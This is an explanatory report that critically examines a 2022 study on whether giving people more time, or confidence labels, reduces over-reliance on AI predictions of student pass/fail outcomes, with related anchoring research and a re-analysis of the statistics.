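# Does more time to decide reduce over-reliance on AI recommendations? The experiments and how to judge them

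## What over-reliance is, and why more time might reduce it

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI model makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Banks use such models to manage credit risk, and doctors use them to help read medical images. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues built a small version of this arrangement for *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020; final version 2022). Participants saw a student's record, which listed the parents' education, weekly hours of study, absences and past failures in the class, along with an AI's prediction of "pass" or "fail". They then had to give their own answer within a time limit. The study tested whether people given more time reject more of the AI's mistakes, and reported that they do.

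### Over-reliance, under-reliance and accuracy

The person in this task can misuse the advice in two ways. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, such as answering "pass" when the AI predicts a pass but the student failed. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Both terms describe outcomes, and neither implies bad reasoning. Someone who can't outperform an AI that is right four times in five is right to follow it every time, but will then over-rely on it whenever it is wrong. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects on similar grounds to the word "bias" for what people did in the student task, since the experimenters had told them that the AI was 85% accurate.

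Anything that makes people warier of the AI across the board will lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance, so a remedy has to pass on both counts. The quantity to measure is the disagreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's answer differs from the AI's, taken separately for right advice (d_right) and wrong advice (d_wrong). If p is the AI's accuracy, the accuracy A of the person's final answers in a two-option task is:

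A = p(1 − d_right) + (1 − p)d_wrong

The AI is right in a share p of cases, and there the person scores by agreeing. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − p, and there the person scores by disagreeing. The under-reliance rate is simply d_right, and the over-reliance rate is 1 − d_wrong. The formula depends on there being only two options, because whoever rejects a wrong "pass" must then answer "fail" and be correct. With three or more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another. Rastogi and colleagues write the same identity in terms of agreement. (Their next equation, which adds time as a variable, drops a "1 −" in front of the agreement rate with wrong advice, so anyone borrowing the formula should take the earlier version.)

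Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people in a hurry reject 10% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 72 right recommendations and reject 8 wrong ones, which makes 80 correct answers, the same score they would have got by following the AI blindly. Suppose that with more time they reject 60% of the wrong recommendations. If nothing else changes, they score 84. If they also start rejecting 20% of the right ones, they score 76, even though over-reliance has fallen by a third. The table compares these cases with the same behaviour with a weaker AI (own calculation, invented figures).

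| | d_right | d_wrong | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | 10% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| More time, more rejection of wrong advice only | 10% | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| More time, more rejection of all advice | 20% | 60% | 76% | 72% |

General wariness lowers accuracy by four points with the strong AI and raises it by two with the weak one. If extra time raises d_wrong by x and d_right by y, accuracy changes by (1 − p)x − py, so it rises only when x is more than p/(1 − p) times y. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, disagreement with wrong advice must rise by more than four percentage points for each point that disagreement with right advice rises. For one that is right 95% of the time, it must rise by more than 19 points (own calculation). The more accurate the AI, the less people can gain from a remedy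 that works by making them doubt it.

Real participants do make this trade-off. Collins points out from the published chart of a second experiment with the student task that whenever people followed less of the wrong advice, they also followed less of the right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Anchoring and adjustment

The main theoretical reason to expect more time to help comes from the psychology of estimation. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used the word "anchoring" for people's tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45%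 for those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Another of their demonstrations used a time limit. High-school students had 5 seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. In 5 seconds a person can multiply the first few numbers and then extrapolate. Those first steps gave the descending group a larger number, and its median estimate was 2,250, compared with 512 for the ascending group. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had the same 5 seconds, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a longer limit would have corrected the error.

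Later work tried to explain why adjustment stops short. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe people as testing whether the current value seems good enough, moving further from the anchor if it does not, and repeating this until they are satisfied. Since most people find a wide range of values plausible, they tend to stop at the edge of the range nearest the anchor. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, reported experiments that support this account, but added that people adjust further when they are able and willing to search for a better estimate. Time affects this ability. Lieder et al. (2017), surveying the literature in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, credit Epley and Gilovich with finding that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all shrink people's adjustments.

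The theory may not apply to AI recommendations, because Epley and Gilovich were studying anchors that people produce for themselves. For example, someone asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest might recall the sea-level figure and work downwards. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich had argued that uncertain anchors from an outside source do not set off adjustment at all. An AI recommendation comes from an outside source, so on that version of the theory people would not adjust away from it even with extra time. According to Lieder et al., however, Simmons and colleagues found that a motive to be accurate increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor, provided people know in which direction to adjust.

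Lieder et al. also offered a reason why stopping short might be sensible. Each further adjustment reduces the expected error but takes time, and eventually the improvement is too small to justify the time. A person who minimises the combined loss from error and time will stop before reaching the best possible estimate, and will stop earlier when time is more valuable. In a companion paper, *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) asked participants to predict when a commuter would catch a bus. In some conditions, participants lost 30 of the 100 available points for each second they spent thinking. When participants generated their own anchors, this penalty reduced the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% of the distance between the anchor and the right answer. When the experimenters supplied the anchors, the reduction was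 smaller, from 37.2% to 28.2%.

That smaller figure is the closest this line of work comes to AI advice, and it concerns the price of time. Nobody in these experiments faced a deadline or had to wait, but the theory also applies to waiting. If a person cannot leave the screen for 25 seconds, thinking for another second within that period takes effort but doesn't delay them, so they should keep adjusting for longer.

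More recent tests have gone against the idea. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four pre-registered studies, publicly recording their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Across 898 participants, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure lay above or below some number. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, and limiting the whole questionnaire to roughly two minutes did not significantly change that gap.

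Two of the four studies are closer to the student task. In one, participants saw a question about the distance between two cities for 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds and could respond only in the last two seconds. They adjusted about as much in 4 seconds as in 22, but their answers tended away from the anchor, so there was no ordinary anchoring for more time to reduce. In the other, 60 participants chose between two answers with either a one-second limit or no limit, and the anchor had no detectable effect in either condition.

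These results apply only partly to AI advice. The two-option study fell short of its planned 100 participants, and its anchors were hints such as "more than 15", which fitted both answers equally well. An AI's "fail" names one of the two answers and comes with a claim to accuracy, so people have a better reason to rely on it. Still, the older evidence now looks weaker. Röseler and colleagues found mixed results in earlier tests of time and anchoring, none of them pre-registered. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of Epley and Gilovich's studies with 657 participants and found robust anchoring, which mental load did not change. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2006 work, of which one failed and one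 had mixed results.

### A simpler explanation

More time might also reduce over-reliance by letting people check the case better, which has little to do with anchoring. A student's record has about ten items, and a person who reads only half of them may miss the one that shows the AI is wrong.

A formula from Rastogi and colleagues makes it possible to put the two explanations side by side. They describe the person as combining three ratios, each raised to a power that stands for its weight:

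odds of "pass" = (evidence in the record)^α × (AI's recommendation)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person weighs everything correctly when all three powers are 1, and anchors on the AI when β is above 1. Suppose passes and fails are equally common and the AI is right 80% of the time on both, so its "pass" counts 4 to 1 in favour of a pass. A careful reader finds that the record favours a fail by 6 to 1. Correct weighing gives odds of 6 to 4 for a fail, so this reader rejects the advice. A reader who finds the same but has β = 2 counts the AI's "pass" as 16 to 1 and follows it. A hurried reader who doesn't anchor at all also follows it after taking in only enough of the record to favour a fail by 3 to 1, because the AI's 4 to 1 outweighs that (own calculation).

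With extra seconds, either of these followers could reject the recommendation instead, and an observer could not tell from a single case which explanation was right. Over many cases, the explanations predict different results. People who give the AI less weight will reject more of its recommendations, including right ones. People who read the record better should, on average, reject more wrong recommendations and fewer right ones, the combination that raises accuracy most under the formula. They should also do better without the AI. Testing that requires a no-advice baseline, which measures how accurate people are on the same cases, in the same time, with no AI.

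### Three things called "more time"

Researchers use the phrase "more time" for at least three interventions, and there is no reason to assume that they have the same effect.

Enforced time is a fixed period that must pass before a person can move on. Rastogi and colleagues used it in the student task. It gives everyone more time but cannot make them use it to think about the decision. If the period is 25 seconds, a person who settles on an answer after 8 may spend the other 17 thinking about something else.

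A deadline can force people to decide sooner than they would choose to, and relaxing it can help only the people it was rushing. Three of the four studies by Röseler and colleagues compared a deadline with no limit. Such a comparison can show that rushing people does harm, but even if a 5-second deadline does harm, people who would choose to take 12 seconds may gain nothing from being made to wait 25.

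The last option is to add a delay before the advice appears. Rastogi and colleagues contrast their design with 2019 work by Park and colleagues, who made people deliberate before showing them the AI's prediction. During the delay, people have no recommendation to anchor on. If they reach a tentative answer, they start from that answer and then consider whether the AI's recommendation is a reason to revise it. On the anchoring account, then, a delay before the advice changes what people adjust from, whereas extra time after it changes how far they adjust. If extra time helps only because people read the record better, ten more seconds with it should help about as much before the advice as after.

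A fixed period can also act as either a deadline or enforced time, depending on how long a person needs. For someone who needs 15 seconds to read a record, a period of 10 seconds is a deadline and a period of 25 seconds is enforced time. An experiment that compares the two periods therefore mixes the effect of no longer being rushed with the effect of having spare time.

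## The 2022 study that reported the effect

Rastogi and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In Experiment 1, the experimenters planted errors among the AI's predictions. People rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. In Experiment 2, the experimenters applied that finding by giving people more time on the cases where the AI was least confident. The errors in this experiment were ones the AI actually made, and extra time without an explanation barely changed how often people caught them.

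### Experiment 1: four lengths of time

The student records came from a public dataset of 1,044 results in mathematics and Portuguese. The experimenters trained the AI, a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that adds up weighted items of information), on 70% of them and took the test cases from the rest. They showed participants the ten items that counted most in the model, so participants had no information that the AI lacked.

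Forty-seven people in the United States took part, for $3.50 plus a $1 bonus to encourage accuracy. They began with 15 training cases. On each one they made a prediction, then saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. During training, but not the test, they also had bar charts showing how results varied with each item in the record.

The experimenters told participants at the start that the AI was 85% accurate, and they trained participants on cases where it was about that accurate. (The nearest possible score on 15 cases is 13 right, or 87%; own calculation.) The model was actually right on 70.8% of the records used to train it and 66.5% of the test records. The experimenters overstated its accuracy on purpose because they wanted people to anchor on the AI and had little time to build its reputation. They add that the same gap can occur in real use, when new cases differ from the training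 data.

Participants saw 36 cases in four blocks of nine, in the same order for everyone, with the AI's prediction shown alongside each record. Each participant had 10 seconds of enforced time per case in one block and 15, 20 and 25 in the others, in random order. A shorter pilot had suggested that 10 seconds was the time people needed and 25 was ample. Because the experimenters shuffled only the times, about 12 people saw each case at each length of time (own calculation). Hard cases, tiredness and growing doubts about the AI should therefore have affected all four times about equally.

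There were eight probe trials, two in each block. For each one, the experimenters took a case of medium difficulty that the AI had predicted correctly with 60% to 80% confidence, and showed participants the opposite prediction. They hypothesized that more time helps people who know enough to give a different answer. Probe trials suit that hypothesis because the record contains evidence for the right result. The experimenters kept the number low in case people who saw many obvious errors stopped trusting the AI.

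Each person had two probe trials at each length of time, so each percentage is based on 94 answers, and the rise from 48% to 67% is about 18 answers (own calculation). In a regression across all four times, the increase was about one percentage point per second, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. People disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the other 28 cases, however long they had.

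Most participants did not regularly use all of their time. In a survey at the end, 15 said they had used the full period frequently, 24 occasionally, 6 rarely and 2 never. The survey did not cover the four time periods separately, so it doesn't show whether people ran out of time at 10 seconds and had plenty left at 25. If they did, the 10-second period worked as a deadline.

### The AI's own errors

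The AI was also wrong on some of the cases that the experimenters had not altered. Rastogi and colleagues report that the predictions participants saw were 58.3% accurate, or 21 right and 15 wrong. Eight of the wrong ones were probe trials, so the other seven were natural errors (own calculation). The published results do not include this count, and they give one disagreement rate for the seven natural errors and the 21 right predictions combined.

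A 10% rejection rate over 28 cases is 2.8 rejections per person. If all of them fell on natural errors, people caught 2.8 of the seven errors, or 40%. That is the highest possible share, and it is lower than the share they caught on the probe trials with only 10 seconds. If the rejections were spread evenly across right and wrong predictions, people caught 10% of the errors.

| AI's prediction | Cases | Share rejected with 10 seconds | Share rejected with 25 seconds |
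|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, planted (probe trial) | 8 | 48% | 67% |
| Wrong, natural error | 7 | 0% to 40% | 0% to 40% |
| Right | 21 | 0% to 13% | 0% to 13% |

The ranges are this report's own calculations and depend on each other. People could have rejected 40% of the natural errors only if they rejected none of the right predictions, and 13% of the right predictions only if they rejected none of the natural errors.

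Natural errors should be harder to catch than the errors on probe trials. On a probe trial, the record favours one answer and the AI displays the other, so anyone who reads the record has a reason to object. A natural error usually happens because the record is misleading, as when a student with good habits and no past failures fails anyway. A person reading the same ten items is likely to be misled too, and another 15 seconds may not help. Experiment 2 has direct evidence that people are misled, because those who worked without the AI were right only 29.8% of the time on the cases where it was confident and wrong.

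The effect of extra time on accuracy in Experiment 1 is unclear. Collins notes that the paper lacks broader accuracy figures, and the counts above only place accuracy between 61% and 77% with 10 seconds and between 65% and 81% with 25 (own calculation). The extra rejections on probe trials add about four percentage points, but the experimenters created the errors in those trials. Someone deciding whether to slow people down at work needs to know whether accuracy improved on the other 28 cases, which can't be determined from the fact that the rejection rate stayed at 10%. With more time, people could have rejected 15 percentage points more of the natural errors and five points fewer of the correct predictions, or the reverse, without changing that rate.

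Collins suspects that the chart contains an error, because he finds such a low disagreement rate on the unmodified cases unbelievable. Experiment 2 gives his suspicion some support, because people with AI advice there rejected at least 36% of the natural errors that the AI made with low confidence. If participants in Experiment 1 had caught natural errors at that rate, those errors would account for about 2.5 of their 2.8 rejections, and they would have wrongly rejected only about 1% of the right predictions (own calculation). That would be remarkably consistent for people with 15 cases of training. But they may have caught few natural errors, since the AI in Experiment 1 had all the information they had. If the chart is wrong, so is the main evidence that extra time didn't change how people responded to right advice.

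### Dividing time by the AI's confidence

Rastogi and colleagues started from settings where people cannot spend plenty of time on every decision, such as a team of experts checking invoices that an AI has flagged as possible fraud. The team has a fixed number of hours and more invoices than it can study closely. If more time reduces over-reliance, the team has to decide which invoices should get it.

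Their answer uses the AI's confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. They divide the cases into low-confidence and high-confidence ones. Let A_L(t) be the accuracy of a person with AI advice on low-confidence cases after t seconds, and A_H(t) the same for high-confidence cases. The rule depends on one assumption, which is that for any shorter time t₁ and longer time t₂:

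A_L(t₁) ≤ A_L(t₂) and A_H(t₁) ≥ A_H(t₂)

In words, more time never lowers accuracy when the AI is unsure, and never raises it when the AI is confident. Under that assumption, the best policy is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and spend everything that is left on the low-confidence ones. If a share q of cases are low-confidence and the budget allows an average of T/N seconds per case, the two times must satisfy:

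q × t_max + (1 − q) × t_min = T/N

If half the cases get the minimum of 10 seconds and half get the maximum of 25, the average is 17.5. The proof starts with everyone getting 17.5 seconds on every case. Switching to the rule adds time to low-confidence cases and removes it from high-confidence ones. By assumption, neither change can reduce accuracy.

The only hard part is therefore justifying the assumption, for which Rastogi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people with no time can only copy the AI, and they rely more on their own judgement as they get more time. This improves accuracy where the person is better than the AI and reduces it where the AI is better. The assumption follows if people are better than the AI on low-confidence cases and worse on high-confidence ones.

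The second reason follows from the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − p)x − py, where p is the AI's accuracy and x and y are the increases in how often people disagree with wrong and right advice, respectively. In Experiment 2, the AI was right on 50% of low-confidence cases and 70% of high-confidence ones. Extra time therefore raises accuracy on low-confidence cases when x is larger than y, and lowers it on high-confidence cases when x is less than about 2.3 times y (own calculation).

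The condition for high-confidence cases can hold only if y is above zero, meaning that extra time makes people reject more of the AI's right predictions. There was no sign of that in Experiment 1. If people with more time rejected more wrong predictions but no more right ones, as the paper's account suggests, extra time would have improved accuracy on high-confidence cases too. The result that motivated the rule is therefore hard to reconcile with half of the assumption behind it.

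Giving people more time on low-confidence cases could be sensible even if extra time never hurts, as long as they use it equally well on low- and high-confidence cases. If extra time only makes people reject more of the AI's errors, it is best spent where those errors are most common. With the figures from Experiment 2, each percentage-point rise in the share of errors people reject adds 0.5 points to accuracy on low-confidence cases and 0.3 points on high-confidence ones (own calculation).

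Rastogi and colleagues keep the minimum above zero because an AI's confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. They chose test cases with confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100% and split them at 75%, so average confidence was roughly 87% in the high group and 62% in the low group. Their AI was overconfident in both groups, with accuracy more than ten percentage points below its average confidence (own calculation).

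### Experiment 2: the rule in use

The experimenters weakened the AI so that people would have something to contribute. They trained it without three of the ten items that participants saw: weekly hours of study, weekly hours out with friends, and enrolment in extra educational support. Participants' training was the same as before, including the claim that the AI was 85% accurate, but the AI was right on only 60% of the 40 test cases.

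Half of the test cases were high-confidence and half low-confidence. Since the AI was 60% accurate overall and 70% accurate on high-confidence cases, it must have been right on 14 of the 20 high-confidence cases and 10 of the 20 low-confidence ones (own calculation). These counts fit the other published figures. They imply that people working alone gave the same answer as the AI in 62.1% of cases, close to the reported 62.3%.

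The experimenters assigned 479 participants at random to five groups. (The published group sizes add up to 480.) One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for each case. The other four had AI advice:

- The constant-time group had 17.5 seconds for every case, which the experimenters rounded to 18 when telling participants.
- The random-time group had either 10 or 25 seconds, regardless of the AI's confidence.
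- The confidence-time group followed the rule, with 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for high-confidence ones, but nobody told them why the time varied.
- The label group had the same times as the confidence-time group and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" on each case.

Where the time varied, it changed only after every five cases, so that participants did not have to switch constantly between fast and slow. The table gives Rastogi and colleagues' results, along with accuracy on the remaining 30 cases, which was calculated for this report.

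| Group | People | Accuracy on the 10 low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 40 cases | Accuracy on the other 30 cases (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 95 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 62% |
| Constant time | 109 | 36.4% | 61.5% | 70% |
| Random time | 95 | 36.2% | 61.1% | 69% |
| Confidence-based time | 85 | 37.5% | 61.0% | 69% |
| Confidence-based time with label | 96 | 43.8% | 61.9% | 68% |
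| AI alone | – | 0% | 60.0% | 80% |

The advice clearly affected people's answers. On the ten low-confidence errors, people who saw the AI's prediction did far worse than people who did not, even when both had 25 seconds. On the 24 cases where the AI was right, people working alone got about 70% right, while the constant-time group got between 80% and 87%, assuming wrong advice did not make them better at the remaining six cases (own calculation). The harm and the benefit nearly cancelled out, and every group scored between 61% and 62% overall. The experimenters had hoped people with the AI would beat both the AI alone and people alone. The label group beat the AI but only equalled people working alone.

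Extra time alone made little difference in Experiment 2. The confidence-time group had 25 seconds on the ten low-confidence errors and caught 37.5% of them, against 36.4% for the group with 17.5 seconds. In Experiment 1, rejection of probe trials had risen by 19 points over 15 seconds. If natural errors responded in the same way, another 7.5 seconds should have added about 9.5 points, but it added 1.1 (own calculation). The comparison between experiments is imperfect because the AI in Experiment 2 had less information and the confidence-time group may have reacted to the pattern of the times. Still, this is the closest the study comes to testing extra time on errors that an AI makes by itself.

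The random-time group could have provided a cleaner test. Its members had 10 seconds on some cases and 25 on others, regardless of the AI's confidence. Comparing their short and long cases would have repeated Experiment 1 with twice as many people and natural errors only, but Rastogi and colleagues report just the group's averages.

### How the claim changed

An earlier version of the paper described a smaller Experiment 2, with 176 participants and no label group. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the confidence-time group answered correctly 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.8% for constant time and 34.2% for random time. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but Rastogi and colleagues wrote in that version's abstract that their time allocation strategy "can effectively de-bias the human" in such cases.

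With the larger sample, the confidence-time group's lead over the average of the other two groups shrank from 4.9 points to 1.2 (own calculation). In the final abstract, Rastogi and colleagues therefore credit the "time allocation strategy with explanation", where the explanation is the confidence label. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that time alone reduces over-reliance is relying on the eight probe trials in Experiment 1.

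The label group's result is stronger. Its 43.8% was significantly higher than the combined result of the other AI-assisted groups (p = 0.003), and Rastogi and colleagues conclude that the label and the time together help in settings prone to over-reliance. They describe all four AI-assisted groups as similar on every other kind of case, but the last column of the table suggests that the label group did slightly worse on those cases. On average, it got 0.74 more of the ten low-confidence errors right than the constant-time group, but only 0.16 more of all 40 cases. It must therefore have got about 0.6 fewer of the other 30 right, which offsets nearly four-fifths of its gain (own calculation). Both that loss and the label group's lead in overall accuracy (p = 0.19) may be due to chance.

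### Why people with less time disagreed more

On high-confidence cases, the results went against the theory. The confidence-time group had only 10 seconds to adjust away from the AI's prediction, so it should have agreed with the AI more often than the other groups did. It agreed 84% of the time, while the constant-time and random-time groups, which averaged 17.5 seconds, agreed 88.1% and 87.9% of the time.

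Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the pattern of times made people distrust the AI. The confidence-time group had long periods only on cases where the AI was right half the time. People in this group therefore studied the AI closely only when it was least accurate, and may have concluded that it was worse than it was. They would then have doubted it in the short cases too, where it was more reliable. The researchers note that this group disagreed with the AI more on average and spent longer on the cases where they disagreed. An earlier version of the paper proposed telling people why the times varied as a remedy, and the researchers say that the label did reduce the problem.

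Time pressure could also explain the result. On a high-confidence case, the record usually points to the same answer as the AI, so a person who reads it properly will agree with the AI because of the evidence. Someone with only 10 seconds may miss part of the record and answer more erratically. If so, extra time would increase agreement with correct advice, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the allocation rule.

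The random-time group could also help decide between these explanations, because its members had 10 seconds on some high-confidence cases but saw no link between time and the AI's reliability. If hurry were the only cause, they would also have agreed with the AI about 84% of the time when given 10 seconds. Their average of 87.9% would then require about 92% agreement when given 25 seconds (own calculation). If distrust were the cause, their agreement should not have dropped on the 10-second cases.

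The published percentages probably describe only the first 176 participants, though the reversal may well be real. The same three figures, 84%, 87.9% and 88.1%, appear in the earlier version, when each of these groups had between 44 and 47 people. The final groups had between 85 and 109, and it would be a striking coincidence for all three figures to stay the same. At least one statistical test in the final version also seems to come from the smaller sample. It compares the confidence-time group with people working alone and has 92 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on sample size. Groups of 85 and 95 people would give 178 (own calculation).

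### Whether the label or the time did the work

The label group had more time on low-confidence cases than the constant-time group, and it also knew which cases those were. Separating the effects of varying time and the label would take four groups, one for each combination of label or no label and varying or constant time. Experiment 2 had three of these groups and lacked the one with the label and constant time.

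Changing the times without a label added 1.1 points on the low-confidence errors, and adding the label to the changed times added another 6.3 (own calculation). Most of the improvement therefore came when the label was added. But it remains unknown whether the label would have helped as much at 17.5 seconds, or whether people needed the longer period to act on it. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the label's effect.

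There are good reasons to think a label could work without extra time. Participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and a "low" label marked the predictions that deserved less trust than that. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had already tested confidence information with the same timing for everyone, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Zhang also co-wrote the 2022 study. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the AI's, and could submit only after a 10-second countdown on each case. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right on similar cases, as a number out of ten.

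People who saw these numbers relied on the AI more when it was confident, while the others relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. Most of the change was in cases where the AI's confidence was above 80%. There was little difference between 60% and 80%, and below 60% people who saw the numbers seemed to rely on the AI slightly less. So a label can change reliance with no change in time. In this task, though, it mainly increased trust in confident predictions, whereas the gain in the student task came from doubting unconfident ones. Accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, so people had no better answer of their own. In the student task, people had three extra items of information, which may be why doubting the AI helped them more.

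A label showing the AI's confidence can also change how much time people choose to spend on a decision. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. They agreed with the AI less and took longer over the diagnosis when it reported low confidence. When it reported high confidence, they trusted it more, over-relied on it and were less accurate. Images on which the AI has low confidence may also be harder for clinicians, which could account for some of the extra time.

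If people in the student task responded in the same way, the word "low" would have led them to use more of their 25 seconds, and the label's effect would have come partly from that extra time. Adding the missing group would show the label's effect at 17.5 seconds. To find out whether the label also changes how people use a longer period, the experimenters would need to compare how long the labelled and unlabelled groups took to answer when both had 25 seconds.

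## How to check the statistics: a bootstrapped regression, weak significance and no pre-registration

The case for extra time in Experiment 1 rests on one statistical test. Rastogi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rate at which people rejected the planted errors at 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds. The slope was 0.01 per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.018. Over the 15 seconds between the shortest and longest periods, that interval implies a rise of between 1.5 and 27 percentage points (own calculation). Enforced time might therefore be a powerful remedy, or its effect might barely justify the wait.

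Collins objects that this is the only test of the pattern, that its result is barely significant, and that the researchers neither pre-registered it nor explained why they chose it. They also did not share their data, so nobody else can try another method. These criticisms are accurate, but readers can still check a good deal using the published numbers.

### How the test works

The method combines a linear regression, which finds the best-fitting straight line, with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the slope would vary from one sample to another. In its usual form it has four steps:

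1. For each length of time, calculate the share of probe trials on which people disagreed with the AI. This gives four averages: d₁₀, d₁₅, d₂₀ and d₂₅.
2. Fit a line through the averages. Because the four times are evenly spaced, the slope is [3(d₂₅ − d₁₀) + (d₂₀ − d₁₅)] / 50.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original data, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Calculate the slope again.
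4. Repeat the third step 5,000 times and find the range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes.

If zero lies outside that range, the slope is statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of resamples, 5,000, affects only how precisely the computer locates the ends of the range. More resamples add no information about people, so 50,000 would give a range of about the same width.

Rastogi and colleagues do not say what they resampled in the third step. It could have been the four averages, the 376 individual answers (47 people with eight probe trials each), or the 47 people. Resampling the averages would be a poor choice, because four numbers allow only 35 different samples, and the interval would mostly show how closely the averages follow a straight line. Resampling answers treats all 376 as independent, while resampling people keeps each person's eight answers together.

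A 95% interval normally extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's chance error. The published interval therefore implies a standard error of about 0.0043. If all 376 answers were independent, it would be about 0.0045 (own calculation). The researchers may well have resampled answers, but resampling people could have produced almost the same figure.

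The rise from 48% to 67% contributes 0.0115 to the slope by itself, but the middle of the published interval is 0.0095. Bootstrap intervals for a slope are usually close to symmetrical, so the estimate was probably near 0.0095 before rounding. For the slope to be that low, people must have rejected about ten percentage points fewer of the errors at 20 seconds than at 15 (own calculation). This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that disagreement increased with time. Either the increase was not steady, or they calculated the slope from something other than the four simple averages.

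### How weak the result is

Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives 2.2 to 2.3, which corresponds to a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03 (own calculation). If time made no difference, two or three in every hundred studies like this one would find a slope at least this far from zero.

The result looks more fragile when expressed as a number of answers. The interval would have included zero if between one and three of the 63 rejections at 25 seconds had gone the other way (own calculation), and one inattentive participant could account for that many.

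The study would still provide some evidence if the interval included zero, since 0.05 is a convention and a p-value of 0.06 is nearly as informative as one of 0.04. Its data fit a much smaller effect nearly as well as a 19-point one, but a reader can easily take "significant" to mean that the study has established the 19-point effect.

### Answers that depend on each other

Eight answers from one person tend to be more alike than single answers from eight people. Someone who distrusts computers may reject the AI's prediction every time, and someone clicking through the task may accept it every time. This is called clustering, and it usually makes results less certain than the number of answers suggests.

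Its effect on this slope is less obvious, because every participant worked at all four lengths of time. A person who rejects everything raises all four averages equally and leaves the slope unchanged. Stable differences between people therefore cancel out, and an analysis that accounts for them can give a narrower interval. The interval should be wider if people differ in how they use extra time, for example if some reread the record while others look away from the screen. It should also be wider if attention drifts, because both of a person's probe trials at a given length of time came from the same block of nine cases.

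Resampling whole participants accounts for all these possibilities. When the computer draws a person, it takes all eight of that person's answers, which preserves any pattern linking them. If it draws individual answers instead, it breaks up the pattern and may give one person three answers at 10 seconds and none at 25.

An earlier version of the paper includes a test that seems to ignore clustering. It compares people working alone with people who had AI advice, on cases where the AI was wrong, and reports 370 degrees of freedom. In a simple comparison of two groups, that number is the count of observations minus two, so the test used 372 observations, but the experiment had fewer than 200 participants. The researchers seem to have entered each person twice, once for low-confidence errors and once for high-confidence ones, as if they were two people. This didn't change the conclusion, because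 the test statistic was −6.68 and would still have been about −4.7 (own calculation) if the second observation from each person had added no information. The slope in Experiment 1 is much closer to the threshold for significance, so the same mistake could change that result.

#### Only eight test cases

Answers also cluster by test case, since everyone saw the same eight probe trials, and neither way of resampling accounts for this. Because the times were shuffled, the slope is a reasonable estimate of the effect of extra time on those eight student records, but anyone applying the result needs to know the effect on student records in general.

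Suppose that 15 more seconds raise the rejection rate by 14 points on the average record, but that the gain varies between records with a standard deviation of 20 points. Time would help a lot on records where the decisive item is easy to overlook, and little on records where people see it at once or never. The average over eight records would then typically be off by about 7 points, however many people took part. Combined with the uncertainty in the published interval, this would widen the interval to run from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 33 (own calculation, with an invented figure for the spread between records).

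A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle both kinds of clustering at once. If P is the probability that a given person rejects the AI's prediction on a given case after t seconds, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bt + u_person + v_case + (w_person + x_case)t

The term b is the average effect of time. The term u allows some people to be more sceptical than others, and v allows some errors to be easier to spot. The terms w and x allow the effect of time to vary by person and by case. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line can predict more than 100%. The rise from 48% to 67% multiplies the odds of rejection by 2.2, or by about 1.05 for each extra second (own calculation).

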